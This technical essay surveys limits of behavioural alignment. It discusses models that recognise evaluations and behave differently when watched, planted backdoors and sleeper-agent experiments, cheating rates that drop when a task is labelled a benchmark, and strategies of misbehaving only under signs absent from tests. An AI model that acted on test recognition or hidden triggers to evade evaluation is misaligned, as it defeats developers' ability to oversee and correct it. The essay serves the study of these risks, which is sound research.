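The true risk gives no weight to inputs outside the sampling distribution, and the loss scores a model's outputs regardless of the reasons for them. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a toy world in which both omissions matter. An agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but half of the later layouts have none.

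Santos-Grueiro compares three agents that can all pass every test. A robust agent avoids the lava everywhere. A cue-following agent steers by the guardrails and gets lost without them. A shortcut-taking agent tries to use as few steps as possible, and it takes the safe path only where there are many guardrails, because tests typically have many.

Testing on layouts without guardrails would separate the robust agent from the others, but it might not separate the cue-follower from the shortcut-taker, since both can end up in the lava. These two need different remedies, because training without guardrails might fix the cue-follower, while the shortcut-taker might learn to rely on some other sign that it is being tested.

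A difference in motives matters in practice only if it leads two models to act differently on some input. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) imagines a gardening system whose goal is to use as little computation as possible. Plain grass would need the least computation to look after, but the system plants native flowers whenever the owner visits, because the owner would otherwise correct it. An owner who scores the garden at every visit will give this system the same marks as one whose goal is to grow native flowers.

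Young defines this kind of deception using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $A$ be the system's goal, $B$ its behaviour, and $O$ a variable that is 1 during observation and 0 otherwise. A deceptive system satisfies

$$I(A;B\mid O=1)\ll I(A;B\mid O=0),$$

so its behaviour reveals much less about its goal while somebody is watching. The definition is clear but hard to apply. A sample gathered under observation contains no information about the right-hand side, and nobody can observe $A$ directly on either side.

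In principle, the loss could score motives as well as harm. With a reliable detector of bad motives, the theorem would bound how often a model acts on them, at least on the sampling distribution. The detector would have to examine the model's internal workings, and Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that particular internal features correspond to robust good behaviour. If the detector were unreliable, the theorem would bound only how often it raises an alarm.

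### When a model can recognise a test

Ordinary changes in the inputs don't depend on whether a model is being tested. If spammers change their methods, the developer of a spam filter can collect new e-mails, and the filter's mistakes will show up in the new sample. If the developer knows how much more common each kind of e-mail has become, reweighting the old sample may be enough. A deceptive model is a harder problem because it may misbehave only when it is not being tested, in which case it will behave well on every new sample that it recognises as a test.

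Santos-Grueiro states this as a theorem. A policy may depend on the conversation so far and on a signal $z$, which is anything that correlates with being tested. Suppose two policies agree on every conversation that a finite test can produce, for every value of $z$ that can occur during the test. Every possible set of test results then has the same probability under both policies, so no analysis of the results can tell the policies apart. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result.

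A second result limits how much behaviour can change between tests and real use. If the two are equally common, then

$$V\le\sqrt{2I},$$

where $V$ is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour, and $I$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the signal and the situation. For example, a signal that is right 80% of the time carries 0.19 nats, which limits the difference to 62 percentage points. A model that misbehaved whenever the signal indicated real use would do so in 80% of real uses and 20% of tests. The difference is 60 points, so the limit is nearly exact. For a signal that is right 55% of the time, the limit is 10 points.

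A model that misbehaved in 20% of its tests would soon be caught, but it could keep a perfect test record by misbehaving only when a sign appears that is never present in tests. If that sign appears in 1% of real uses, the model can misbehave in that 1%. Average skill at recognising tests is therefore an imperfect measure of the danger.

That average skill is already considerable. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers scored higher than its predecessors. Models may also recognise some tests from their subject alone. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*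 (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not use models for yet. A well-informed model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test.

The evidence that models act on this recognition is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use, whereas a deceptive model would be expected to do better in tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects.

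In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. The behaviour of its later model Claude Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive to this distinction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick and very tentative experiment that added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% and 53%).

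cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes a related result for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

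None of these findings shows that a model has a hidden goal, since a line about a benchmark may simply act as a reminder of the rules. Whatever the reason for the behaviour, a certificate computed on prompts that include the line could correctly put Fable 5.2's cheating rate on that task at close to 7%, but it would not cover the same task without the line.

Developers can reduce the problem by drawing the sample from real use. A model that misbehaves whenever it is in real use will then misbehave in the sample. But the sample will still lack conditions that have not yet occurred, such as a later date or a rare opportunity to do serious damage.

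### Experiments with planted conditions

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built models like $h'$. They trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the bad behaviour survived later safety training on prompts without the trigger.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a stronger effect, in which training on one kind of prompt made a model worse on another. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on two sets of example answers to school-level science questions. Each question began with the label "A" or "B". In one set, a character called Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. In the other, a character called Bob did the reverse. The fine-tuned model responded as Alice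 about half the time and as Bob the other half.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma model's 65%. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. A bound computed on questions labelled A would be valid for the final model, but would not apply to the same questions labelled B.

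A simple calculation shows why training acts as a selection among policies. Let the model follow policy $i$ with probability $w_i=e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, where $\eta_i$ is an adjustable score (not the failure probability), and let $r_i$ be the average reward of that policy in training. The model's average reward is $\bar R=\sum_i w_i r_i$, and gradient ascent changes the scores at the rate

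$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R).$$

Policies with above-average reward gain weight, and in the end only those with the highest reward remain. If two policies tie for the highest reward $r^*$, as $h$ and $h'$ would, the difference between their scores changes at the rate $(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar R)$. The one that starts with more weight extends its lead until $\bar R$ reaches $r^*$, when both weights stop changing. Which policy ends up ahead therefore depends on the starting weights, and training need not eliminate the other.

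Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether regular retraining on recent tasks would help. They labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and planted three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. After training on questions labelled 2025, it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after training on 2026 it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Each round of training moved the cutoff one year later, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 remained zero throughout.

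These results depend heavily on which policies the researchers planted. None of the policies answered under every label, so reinforcement learning could not simply select one that generalized. The researchers could have included such a policy to see whether training would select it. The experiments do show that a model can succeed in training and fail elsewhere even when it has the necessary ability, and that further training doesn't always fix this.

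### An impossibility theorem about honesty

A similar problem arises when developers train a model to report what it knows. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". A fact is latent if the developers can't observe it directly, so they have to rely on their own best guess about it when they reward the model's reports.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples without mistakes. The model might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict which label the engineer would give. Both rules fit the training examples perfectly, but the second calls code correct when its bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

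In their formal version, an answer is honest if it is the one the model itself considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most probable. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator's best guess is always right on the training distributions.
- It is wrong on at least one other distribution.
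- Training is indifferent between models that perform optimally on the training distributions, which means that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same optimal behaviour on the training distributions. A model that tries to match the evaluator everywhere is therefore optimal in training, and an indifferent training process might produce it. Where the evaluator is wrong, this model repeats the evaluator's error.

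The proof adapts the construction with $h$ and $h'$, replacing conditions with goals. An evaluation simulator need not be deceptive in the full sense, since it may have no plan to act differently later. The theorem also gives no probability that training will produce such a simulator.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, since it would not apply to a training process that reliably preferred honest models among those with equal rewards. The paper's abstract omits this assumption and states that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest model. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the task easier than it may be in practice.

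They prove a stronger result for when the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. In almost all decision problems of the simple kind they consider, every optimal model is dishonest, and the proof does not rely on indifference. This matters for certificates based on human labels. If the people labelling a sample consistently overlook one kind of harm, a model that also overlooks it has a lower risk than one that recognises it and, at equal description length, a lower bound.

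### Would training find such a model?

It is plausible that ordinary training would never produce $h'$ if its condition is an arbitrary trigger, such as the name of a bank. The condition does not occur in training, so no example rewards a network for storing it. Barzdukas and colleagues had to plant their conditions deliberately.

The reply is less convincing for a model that pursues a goal and understands its own situation. Such a model needs no stored trigger, because it can work out when bad behaviour would succeed. Its description might be longer or shorter than that of $h$, and would not consist of $h$ plus 1,000 extra bits.

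The reply may be right, but it is a claim about inductive bias, and the bound does not depend on how training produced the model. The results on latent knowledge and on the mouse and the cheese also do not account for inductive bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they show only that the failure is possible.

The prior in a bound is only a reference weighting, so the ratio of the weights it gives $h$ and $h'$ is not evidence about which of the two training produced. This is true even when the code uses 1,000 more bits for $h'$ than for $h$, which gives $h$ a weight $2^{1000}$ times as large.

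## How to extend a bound to a changed distribution

A bound for one distribution can also limit the risk on another, but only if we know something about how the two differ. Let $R_{\text{old}}(h)$ be the risk of a model $h$ on the distribution that produced the sample, and $R_{\text{new}}(h)$ its risk in deployment. For example, the coding assistant $h'$ inserts a security flaw whenever a condition $c$ holds. Suppose that $c$ holds for one training input in a billion but for one deployment input in a hundred, that nothing else changes, and that only these flaws count as harm. Then $R_{\text{old}}(h') = 10^{-9}$ and $R_{\text{new}}(h') = 10^{-2}$.

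### Distance between the distributions

The simplest correction uses the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$R_{\text{new}}(h)\le R_{\text{old}}(h)+\mathrm{TV}.$$

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves an inequality of this form by treating each new example as an old one that, with probability $\mathrm{TV}$, somebody has replaced. In the worst case, every replacement causes harm. In the test case, the distance is just under 1%, and the bound for $h'$ is 1%, which equals its new risk.

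In practice the distance is usually unknown. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan note in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) that even in simple cases, the number of examples needed to test whether two distributions are close grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The distance also includes changes that don't affect the model. If every deployment prompt carries a date later than any in training, the two distributions have no inputs in common, so the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, even for a model that ignores dates.

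Discrepancy bounds count only the changes that affect how often classifiers disagree. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known one in 2010. In the form that Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) give in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, every classifier $h$ in a class $H$ satisfies

$$R_{\text{new}}(h)\le R_{\text{old}}(h)+\sup_{f,f'\in H}\left|D_{\text{new}}(f,f')-D_{\text{old}}(f,f')\right|+\lambda.$$

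Here $D(f,f')$ is the probability that $f$ and $f'$ disagree, and the middle term is the discrepancy. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of old and new risk that any single classifier in $H$ achieves.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the proof, which compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves this lowest sum. On new inputs, $h$ is wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs exceeds their rate on old inputs by at most the discrepancy. On old inputs, they disagree only if one of them is wrong.

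Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the discrepancy. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) relates it to the error of the best classifier for telling old inputs from new ones. But every method Klivans and colleagues knew for computing the discrepancy takes exponential time, even for simple classes. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new distribution. If no single classifier does well on both distributions, $\lambda$ is large and the bound is useless, even if the inputs look similar.

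If $H$ contains two classifiers that, like $h$ and $h'$, disagree only when $c$ holds, the discrepancy is at least 1%. If $c$ holds for every input after a certain date, and all deployment inputs come after that date, the discrepancy is 100%. Removing the second classifier from $H$ lowers the discrepancy, but then the theorem no longer covers that classifier.

A newer bound, from *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026), avoids this dilemma by comparing the model with every classifier in a reference class, which need not contain the model. If the class contained a reliable classifier and none that misbehaves under $c$, the discrepancy would be large for $h'$ and could be small for $h$, and a developer could detect the difference using unlabelled inputs. However, a developer who could assemble such a class would already have solved most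 of the problem.

Stavropoulos also removes the old risk from the bound, leaving only $\lambda$, the discrepancy and a small error term. For this to work, the model must be trained to disagree with each reference classifier only slightly more often, if at all, than the correct labels do. If the best reference classifier is wrong 5% of the time and the distribution has not changed, $\lambda$ is 10%. The usual bound for that classifier is then 15%, while the new method gives about 10%.

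Germain and colleagues adapt the discrepancy bound to PAC-Bayes by averaging over a posterior $Q$ instead of taking the worst pair of classifiers:

$$R_{\text{new}}(Q)\le R_{\text{old}}(Q)+\tfrac12\left|d_{\text{new}}(Q)-d_{\text{old}}(Q)\right|+\left|e_{\text{new}}(Q)-e_{\text{old}}(Q)\right|.$$

For two classifiers drawn from $Q$, $d(Q)$ is the chance that they disagree and $e(Q)$ is the chance that both are wrong. These averages are easier to compute than the worst case, but $e_{\text{new}}$ again requires labels from the new distribution. The bound is also uninformative for the language-model certificates, whose posteriors put all their weight on one model. Both draws are then the same model, so $d$ is zero and $e$ equals the risk. The inequality becomes $R_{\text{new}}\le R_{\text{old}}+|R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}}|$, which is true of any two numbers.

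### Density ratios

Suppose that no example is more than $B$ times as likely in deployment as in training. Reweighting the old examples by this ratio gives the new risk, so

$$R_{\text{new}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\,\text{loss}\right]\le B\,R_{\text{old}}(h).$$

In the test case, $B$ is at least $0.01/10^{-9}$, or 10 million, so limiting the new risk to 1% requires an old risk of at most one in a billion. Certifying that old risk requires about 3 billion held-out examples without a failure, or 58 billion for an 80-bit update. Only about three of the 3 billion examples would meet the condition.

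Because the density-ratio bound multiplies the old risk instead of adding a distance to it, it has the advantage of shrinking in proportion to that risk. If $h'$ inserted the flaw on only a tenth of the inputs where $c$ holds, its old risk would be one in 10 billion and the density-ratio bound would fall to 0.1%, while the total-variation bound would stay at about 1%.

The second PAC-Bayes bound of Germain and colleagues also allows a kind of average of the ratio instead of its maximum. For a single model and the root mean square of the ratio, it is

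$$R_{\text{new}}(h)\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{R_{\text{old}}(h)}+\eta_{\text{out}}.$$

In the test case, the first factor is only 316, but it now multiplies the square root of the old risk, so limiting the new risk to 1% still requires an old risk of one in a billion.

The term $\eta_{\text{out}}$ covers new examples that the old distribution never produces. No finite $B$ exists for these examples, and the old sample doesn't limit the loss on them, so the bound has to allow for harm on every one. If $c$ never holds in training but holds for 1% of deployment inputs, $\eta_{\text{out}}$ can be as large as 1%. If $c$ is the condition that a certain date has passed, $\eta_{\text{out}}$ can be 100%.

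Density ratios work best for modest changes in a known mixture. Lamb and colleagues allow the generator in their certificate to be a combination of several models. Suppose ten models each produced a tenth of the responses, and a developer then deploys only one of them, with the same prompts. $B$ is then 10, so a certified harm rate of 0.1% for the mixture becomes 1% for the single model. The same factor raises their best error bound on Egida from 36% to 360%, which is vacuous.

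### Labelled examples from the new distribution

A developer who can label examples from the new distribution doesn't need to know how it differs from the old one. Zhu and colleagues prove this for their reinforcement-learning bound. If the choice of model does not depend on the new sample, the new accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2m}},$$

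where $m$ is the number of new questions and $k$ is the number of answers to each. As in any held-out test, the prior plays no part.

They tested each of their four students on the other three subjects. With 4,096 questions and 64 answers to each, the formula gives a penalty of 2.4 points. All twelve bounds were non-vacuous, and nine were above the base model's accuracy. The largest gain was for the mathematics student, whose bound on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The worst result was for the database student, whose bound on mathematics was 4 points below the base model's accuracy.

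For the test case, 300 labelled deployment examples without a failure are enough to limit the new risk to 1% with 95% confidence, whereas the same guarantee would take 3 billion examples from the old distribution. The deployment test works because it is likely to include the condition under which $h'$ misbehaves. If $h'$ misbehaves on 1% of deployment inputs, its chance of passing all 300 is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%.

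Such a sample still lacks conditions that have not yet occurred. If $c$ is a date in 2030, the developer can't collect a sample that includes it until after the harm has begun, unless they test the model on the new inputs before letting it act on them.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the need for new labels by letting a classifier decline to answer. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses labelled examples from the old distribution and an equal number of unlabelled inputs from the new one.

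1. Train a classifier $h$ from a class $C$ on the old examples.
2. Look for another classifier in $C$ that agrees with $h$ on every old example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs.
3. Decline to answer wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no such classifier is left.

For example, suppose the correct rule is "yes" inside some interval of numbers and "no" outside it. The answer is uncertain in the two gaps between the outermost "yes" examples and the nearest "no" examples. If many new inputs fall in those gaps, the algorithm declines to answer there.

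The proof assumes that the correct rule $f$ is in $C$ and is the same for old and new inputs. Then $f$ agrees with $h$ on all the old examples. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs that it still answers, $f$ would meet the requirement in step 2, so the algorithm could not have stopped. The proof does not require a description of the inputs on which $h$ is wrong. It applies even if training has produced a classifier like $h'$, as long as the condition appears often enough in the batch. It also applies if an adversary who knows $h$ picks the new inputs.

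With probability at least $1-\eta$, the classifier gives a wrong answer on at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of new inputs and declines to answer on at most $\varepsilon^*$ of old ones, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\eta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of old examples and $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $C$, the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in $C$ can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. Limiting wrong answers to 1% takes about 60 million old examples if $d$ is 10, and 7.5 billion if $d$ is 1,000. Some of this requirement is unavoidable, since for some classes no algorithm can do better than an error proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$.

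The theorem doesn't guarantee that the classifier will answer many new inputs, because its upper bound on the share declined is $\varepsilon^*$ plus the total variation distance, which can be close to 1. If $C$ is rich enough to contain, for every group of unfamiliar inputs, a classifier that differs from $h$ only on that group, the algorithm declines nearly everything unfamiliar. The class of all large neural networks is probably that rich. Learners that ask a human when their hypotheses disagree face a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness.

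### Testing for a shift

Klivans and colleagues proposed a coarser version, testable learning with distribution shift, in which the algorithm accepts or rejects the whole batch of new inputs. If it accepts, its classifier must have low error on the new distribution. If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, it must accept.

One such algorithm averages each product of up to $k$ input coordinates over the new batch and compares the result with the average under the old distribution. If any of these averages differ noticeably, it rejects the batch. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the old labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the averages match up to a high enough degree, two polynomials that are close on the old inputs are also close on the new ones.

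These guarantees hold for simple classes, such as halfspaces (rules that divide the inputs by a flat boundary) and small decision trees. The old inputs must also follow a known, simple distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. Text does not follow such a distribution. For some other classes, including convex sets, every such algorithm takes time exponential in the number of dimensions. If no classifier in the class is perfect on both distributions, the error guarantee must also include a multiple of $\lambda$.

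*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an efficient method for rejecting whole batches can be turned into an efficient method for declining single inputs, if both work for every distribution. Without assumptions about the old distribution, testing for a shift is therefore probably intractable even for halfspaces. The learner can avoid this obstacle for halfspaces if, before seeing the new batch, it can request labels for inputs of its choice.

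The original definition also lets an algorithm reject any batch whose distribution has changed at all, which in practice could mean every batch. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives algorithms that tolerate a shift of size $\theta$, but they add $4\sqrt\theta$ to the error guarantee. A tolerance of 1% adds 40 percentage points. The tolerance has to be at most 1 in 160,000 to add no more than 1 point.

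### Assumptions about how the trigger was chosen

Abstention and shift tests need a batch of new inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who must judge a single input as it arrives. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker picks a distribution and an original function $f$ from a class $F$.
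2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a function $f^*$ in $F$ that differs from $f$ at the trigger, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which.

With unlimited computing time, the best probability of success that the defender can guarantee is

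$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender learns to predict the function's values from a small sample of its own behaviour, then checks whether its value at the suspicious input matches the prediction.

Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. A sample of about 10,000 inputs has only a 1% chance of containing one where $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so its labels almost always match the original function $f$. A suitable learner trained on this sample then mispredicts $f$ on at most 1% of random inputs. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

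The 1% is an average over random inputs, so it applies to the trigger only because the trigger is random too. An attacker who could choose the trigger might pick an input on which the prediction fails. More fundamentally, the defender could not tell whether the attacker had added unusual behaviour to a normal function or removed it from an unusual one.

The theorem also requires $\varepsilon$ to be far smaller than one over the VC dimension. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, it therefore gives no useful confidence in the test case, where the two assistants differ on one training input in a billion. Also, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes roughly every function a computer can evaluate quickly.

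Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, obtains a result more favourable to defenders when attackers can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If such an attacker can teach a model to recognise a condition, a defender with equally many labelled examples of that condition can learn to recognise it by running the same training procedure. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, conditions that were easy to install were also easy to reconstruct. When the condition was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, both the attack and the defence failed.

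The defender still has to find those labelled examples, and Kaneko notes that access to the model's weights does not supply them. An attacker who edits the weights directly can also hide a condition that no efficient defender could reconstruct.

### Conditions nobody has named

The total-variation and density-ratio bounds cover all conditions, even unforeseen ones, but they require a value for the distance or for $B$. An unforeseen condition that is absent from the old sample could make $B$ arbitrarily large. A bound based on new labelled examples requires neither value. New examples can reveal an unforeseen condition that occurs regularly in deployment, but not one that first occurs after those examples are collected.

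Abstention comes closest to what a safety guarantee needs, because it requires neither a description of the condition nor an example of the harm. It still misses conditions that are too rare in the batch, including a single opportunity to do serious damage. The backdoor theorem covers a single input, but only if that input is drawn at random from the original distribution. A deceptive model that waits for a good opportunity breaks that assumption, because the input it acts on depends on what it could gain.

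Abstention also requires the class of candidate rules to include the correct one, which the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound doesn't have to do. The class must be small enough that the candidates still agree on most new inputs.

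## What a prior must satisfy to support a claim about motives

If two models behave identically on every training example, the examples give no reason to prefer one to the other. Any preference has to rest on a judgement that somebody could have made before seeing the data, which Bayesian reasoning expresses as a prior.

### Why the data cancel out

Let $h$ be a coding assistant that behaves as intended everywhere, $h'$ a deceptive one, and $S$ the training data. Suppose that $P(h)$ and $P(h')$ are beliefs about how strongly training leans towards each model before it sees any data. Dividing Bayes' rule for $h$ by Bayes' rule for $h'$ gives

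$$\frac{P(h\mid S)}{P(h'\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid h)}{P(S\mid h')}\cdot\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}.$$

Here $P(S\mid h)$ is the probability that $h$ assigns to the data. If both models predict the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however many examples the data contains.

The prior decides between two models only if their predictions match very closely. For a language model, $P(S\mid h) = 2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the total log loss on $S$ in bits. If $h'$ does worse than $h$ by one ten-millionth of a bit per token over a billion tokens, the difference is 100 bits, and the data favour $h$ by $2^{100}$ to 1. But a deceptive model has a reason to imitate the intended one exactly, and if it succeeds, only the prior can favour one over the other.

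With a code-based prior, the prior odds of $h$ over $h'$ depend only on the difference in their description lengths. The table covers the case where $h$ and $h'$ are the only candidates and fit the data equally well.

| Extra bits that the intended model needs | Odds, intended to deceptive | Chance that the model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (it is shorter) | about 1 million to 1 | 0.0001% |
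| −1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 to $1.3\times10^{30}$ | practically 100% |

### A prior that may be wrong and one that must be right

Suppose two engineers use different codes. One code describes the intended assistant in 100 fewer bits than the deceptive one, and the other needs 100 more. Both engineers' bounds are valid, and with long descriptions and a large sample, the 100 bits barely change the PAC-Bayes penalty. But if the engineers read their codes as beliefs, one concludes that the model is almost certainly honest and the other that it is almost certainly deceptive. At least one of them is badly wrong, and they can't find out which by collecting more data from the training distribution.

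*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) shows that, for a large class of PAC-Bayes bounds, the best guarantee any posterior can achieve depends on the prior only through the weight it places at each level of empirical risk. Since $h$ and $h'$ have the same empirical risk, moving all of $h$'s weight to $h'$ would not change the best guarantee, even though a claim about motives depends on how the prior divides weight between them.

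A similar contrast exists between predicting and acting. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied priors of the Solomonoff type, which give positive weight to every computable possibility. Changing the programming language used to define such a prior changes the number of errors in predicting a deterministic sequence by at most a constant. But for AIXI, an idealized agent that uses such a prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" under which any departure from a given policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. AIXI follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward does not fall too close to zero, so it never makes the departure that would show the prior to be wrong.

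A broad prior is therefore not enough. The dogmatic prior gives some weight to every computable environment, including the true one, but the agent never collects the evidence that would correct the prior's bias. The same problem arises when a hidden condition never occurs in training.

### Requirements for a safety claim

Much of the thinking about what such a prior would need comes from a discussion of a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) describes a learner that imitates a human and asks for help when plausible hypotheses about the human disagree. "Inner alignment" means that the model that training selects pursues the intended goal. Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger were among the commenters.

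A safety claim based on a prior has the following requirements.

| Requirement | What a PAC-Bayes bound supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| a definition of the forbidden property that applies to a model | a loss that scores outputs | a test for deception in the model itself |
| a stated set of circumstances | the sampling distribution | rare or future occasions on which a deceptive model would act |
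| a prior that matches the training process | validity for any prior fixed in advance | evidence about what training tends to produce |
| a limit on the malign mass ε relative to the intended weight $w$ | weights that sum to at most 1 | an estimate of $\varepsilon/w$ |
| a tolerance suited to catastrophe | a limit on an average, with failure probability η | a limit on the chance of one disastrous act |

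Defining which hypotheses are malign is difficult even on paper. Kosoy assumed that a predictor is safe if it uses only the part of the prior without malign hypotheses, but wanted a formal justification for this. Kosoy also pointed out that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis, so sorting hypotheses one by one into harmless and malign may not be enough. Kosoy suggested instead assuming that any dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe, even given a description of the human.

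Kosoy proposed training a model in artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior. If the real world is like another draw from that prior, the model can't tell training from real use. Running it in $n$ such worlds, each for as long as its later use will last, would reduce the chance of failure to the order of $1/n$. Hubinger objected that a useful system will read text from the internet, from which it can learn what year it is or whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. It could then wait for such an event before misbehaving. Kosoy replied that this is an objection to the assumption that the real world resembles a draw from the prior. That seems right, but a developer would still have to defend the assumption.

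A claim about motives also needs a prior that describes training. Even if $P$ perfectly described training's initial biases, Bayes' rule would give the right odds only if training selected models in proportion to their posterior weight. Suppose the intended model needs one more bit than the deceptive one. Sampling from the posterior would return the intended model a third of the time, but always choosing the model with the highest posterior weight would never return it. Hubinger thought gradient descent was closer to the second process, because it searches locally and ends with a single model. Kosoy expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian reasoning with some rich prior. Hubinger accepted that some approximation must hold, but doubted that it would yield useful error bounds.

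The fourth requirement compares total weights. If every malign hypothesis fits the data as well as the intended one, and the data eliminate everything else, the chance that a draw from the posterior is malign is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+w}.$$

Since ε is a sum, many hypotheses with long descriptions can outweigh one with a short description. For models that consist of $h$ plus an addition, such as a trigger and a harmful response, the Kraft inequality limits the sum. If $|a|$ is the length of an addition $a$ and the additions form a prefix-free code, then

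$$\sum_a 2^{-(L(h)+|a|)}=2^{-L(h)}\sum_a 2^{-|a|}\le 2^{-L(h)}=w.$$

All possible additions to $h$ together have no more prior weight than $h$ itself, however many triggers there are, and many of these additions would be harmless. If every deceptive model consisted of $h$ plus such an addition, $\varepsilon/w$ would be at most 1. The ratio can be much larger only if some malign models have descriptions that do not contain $h$.

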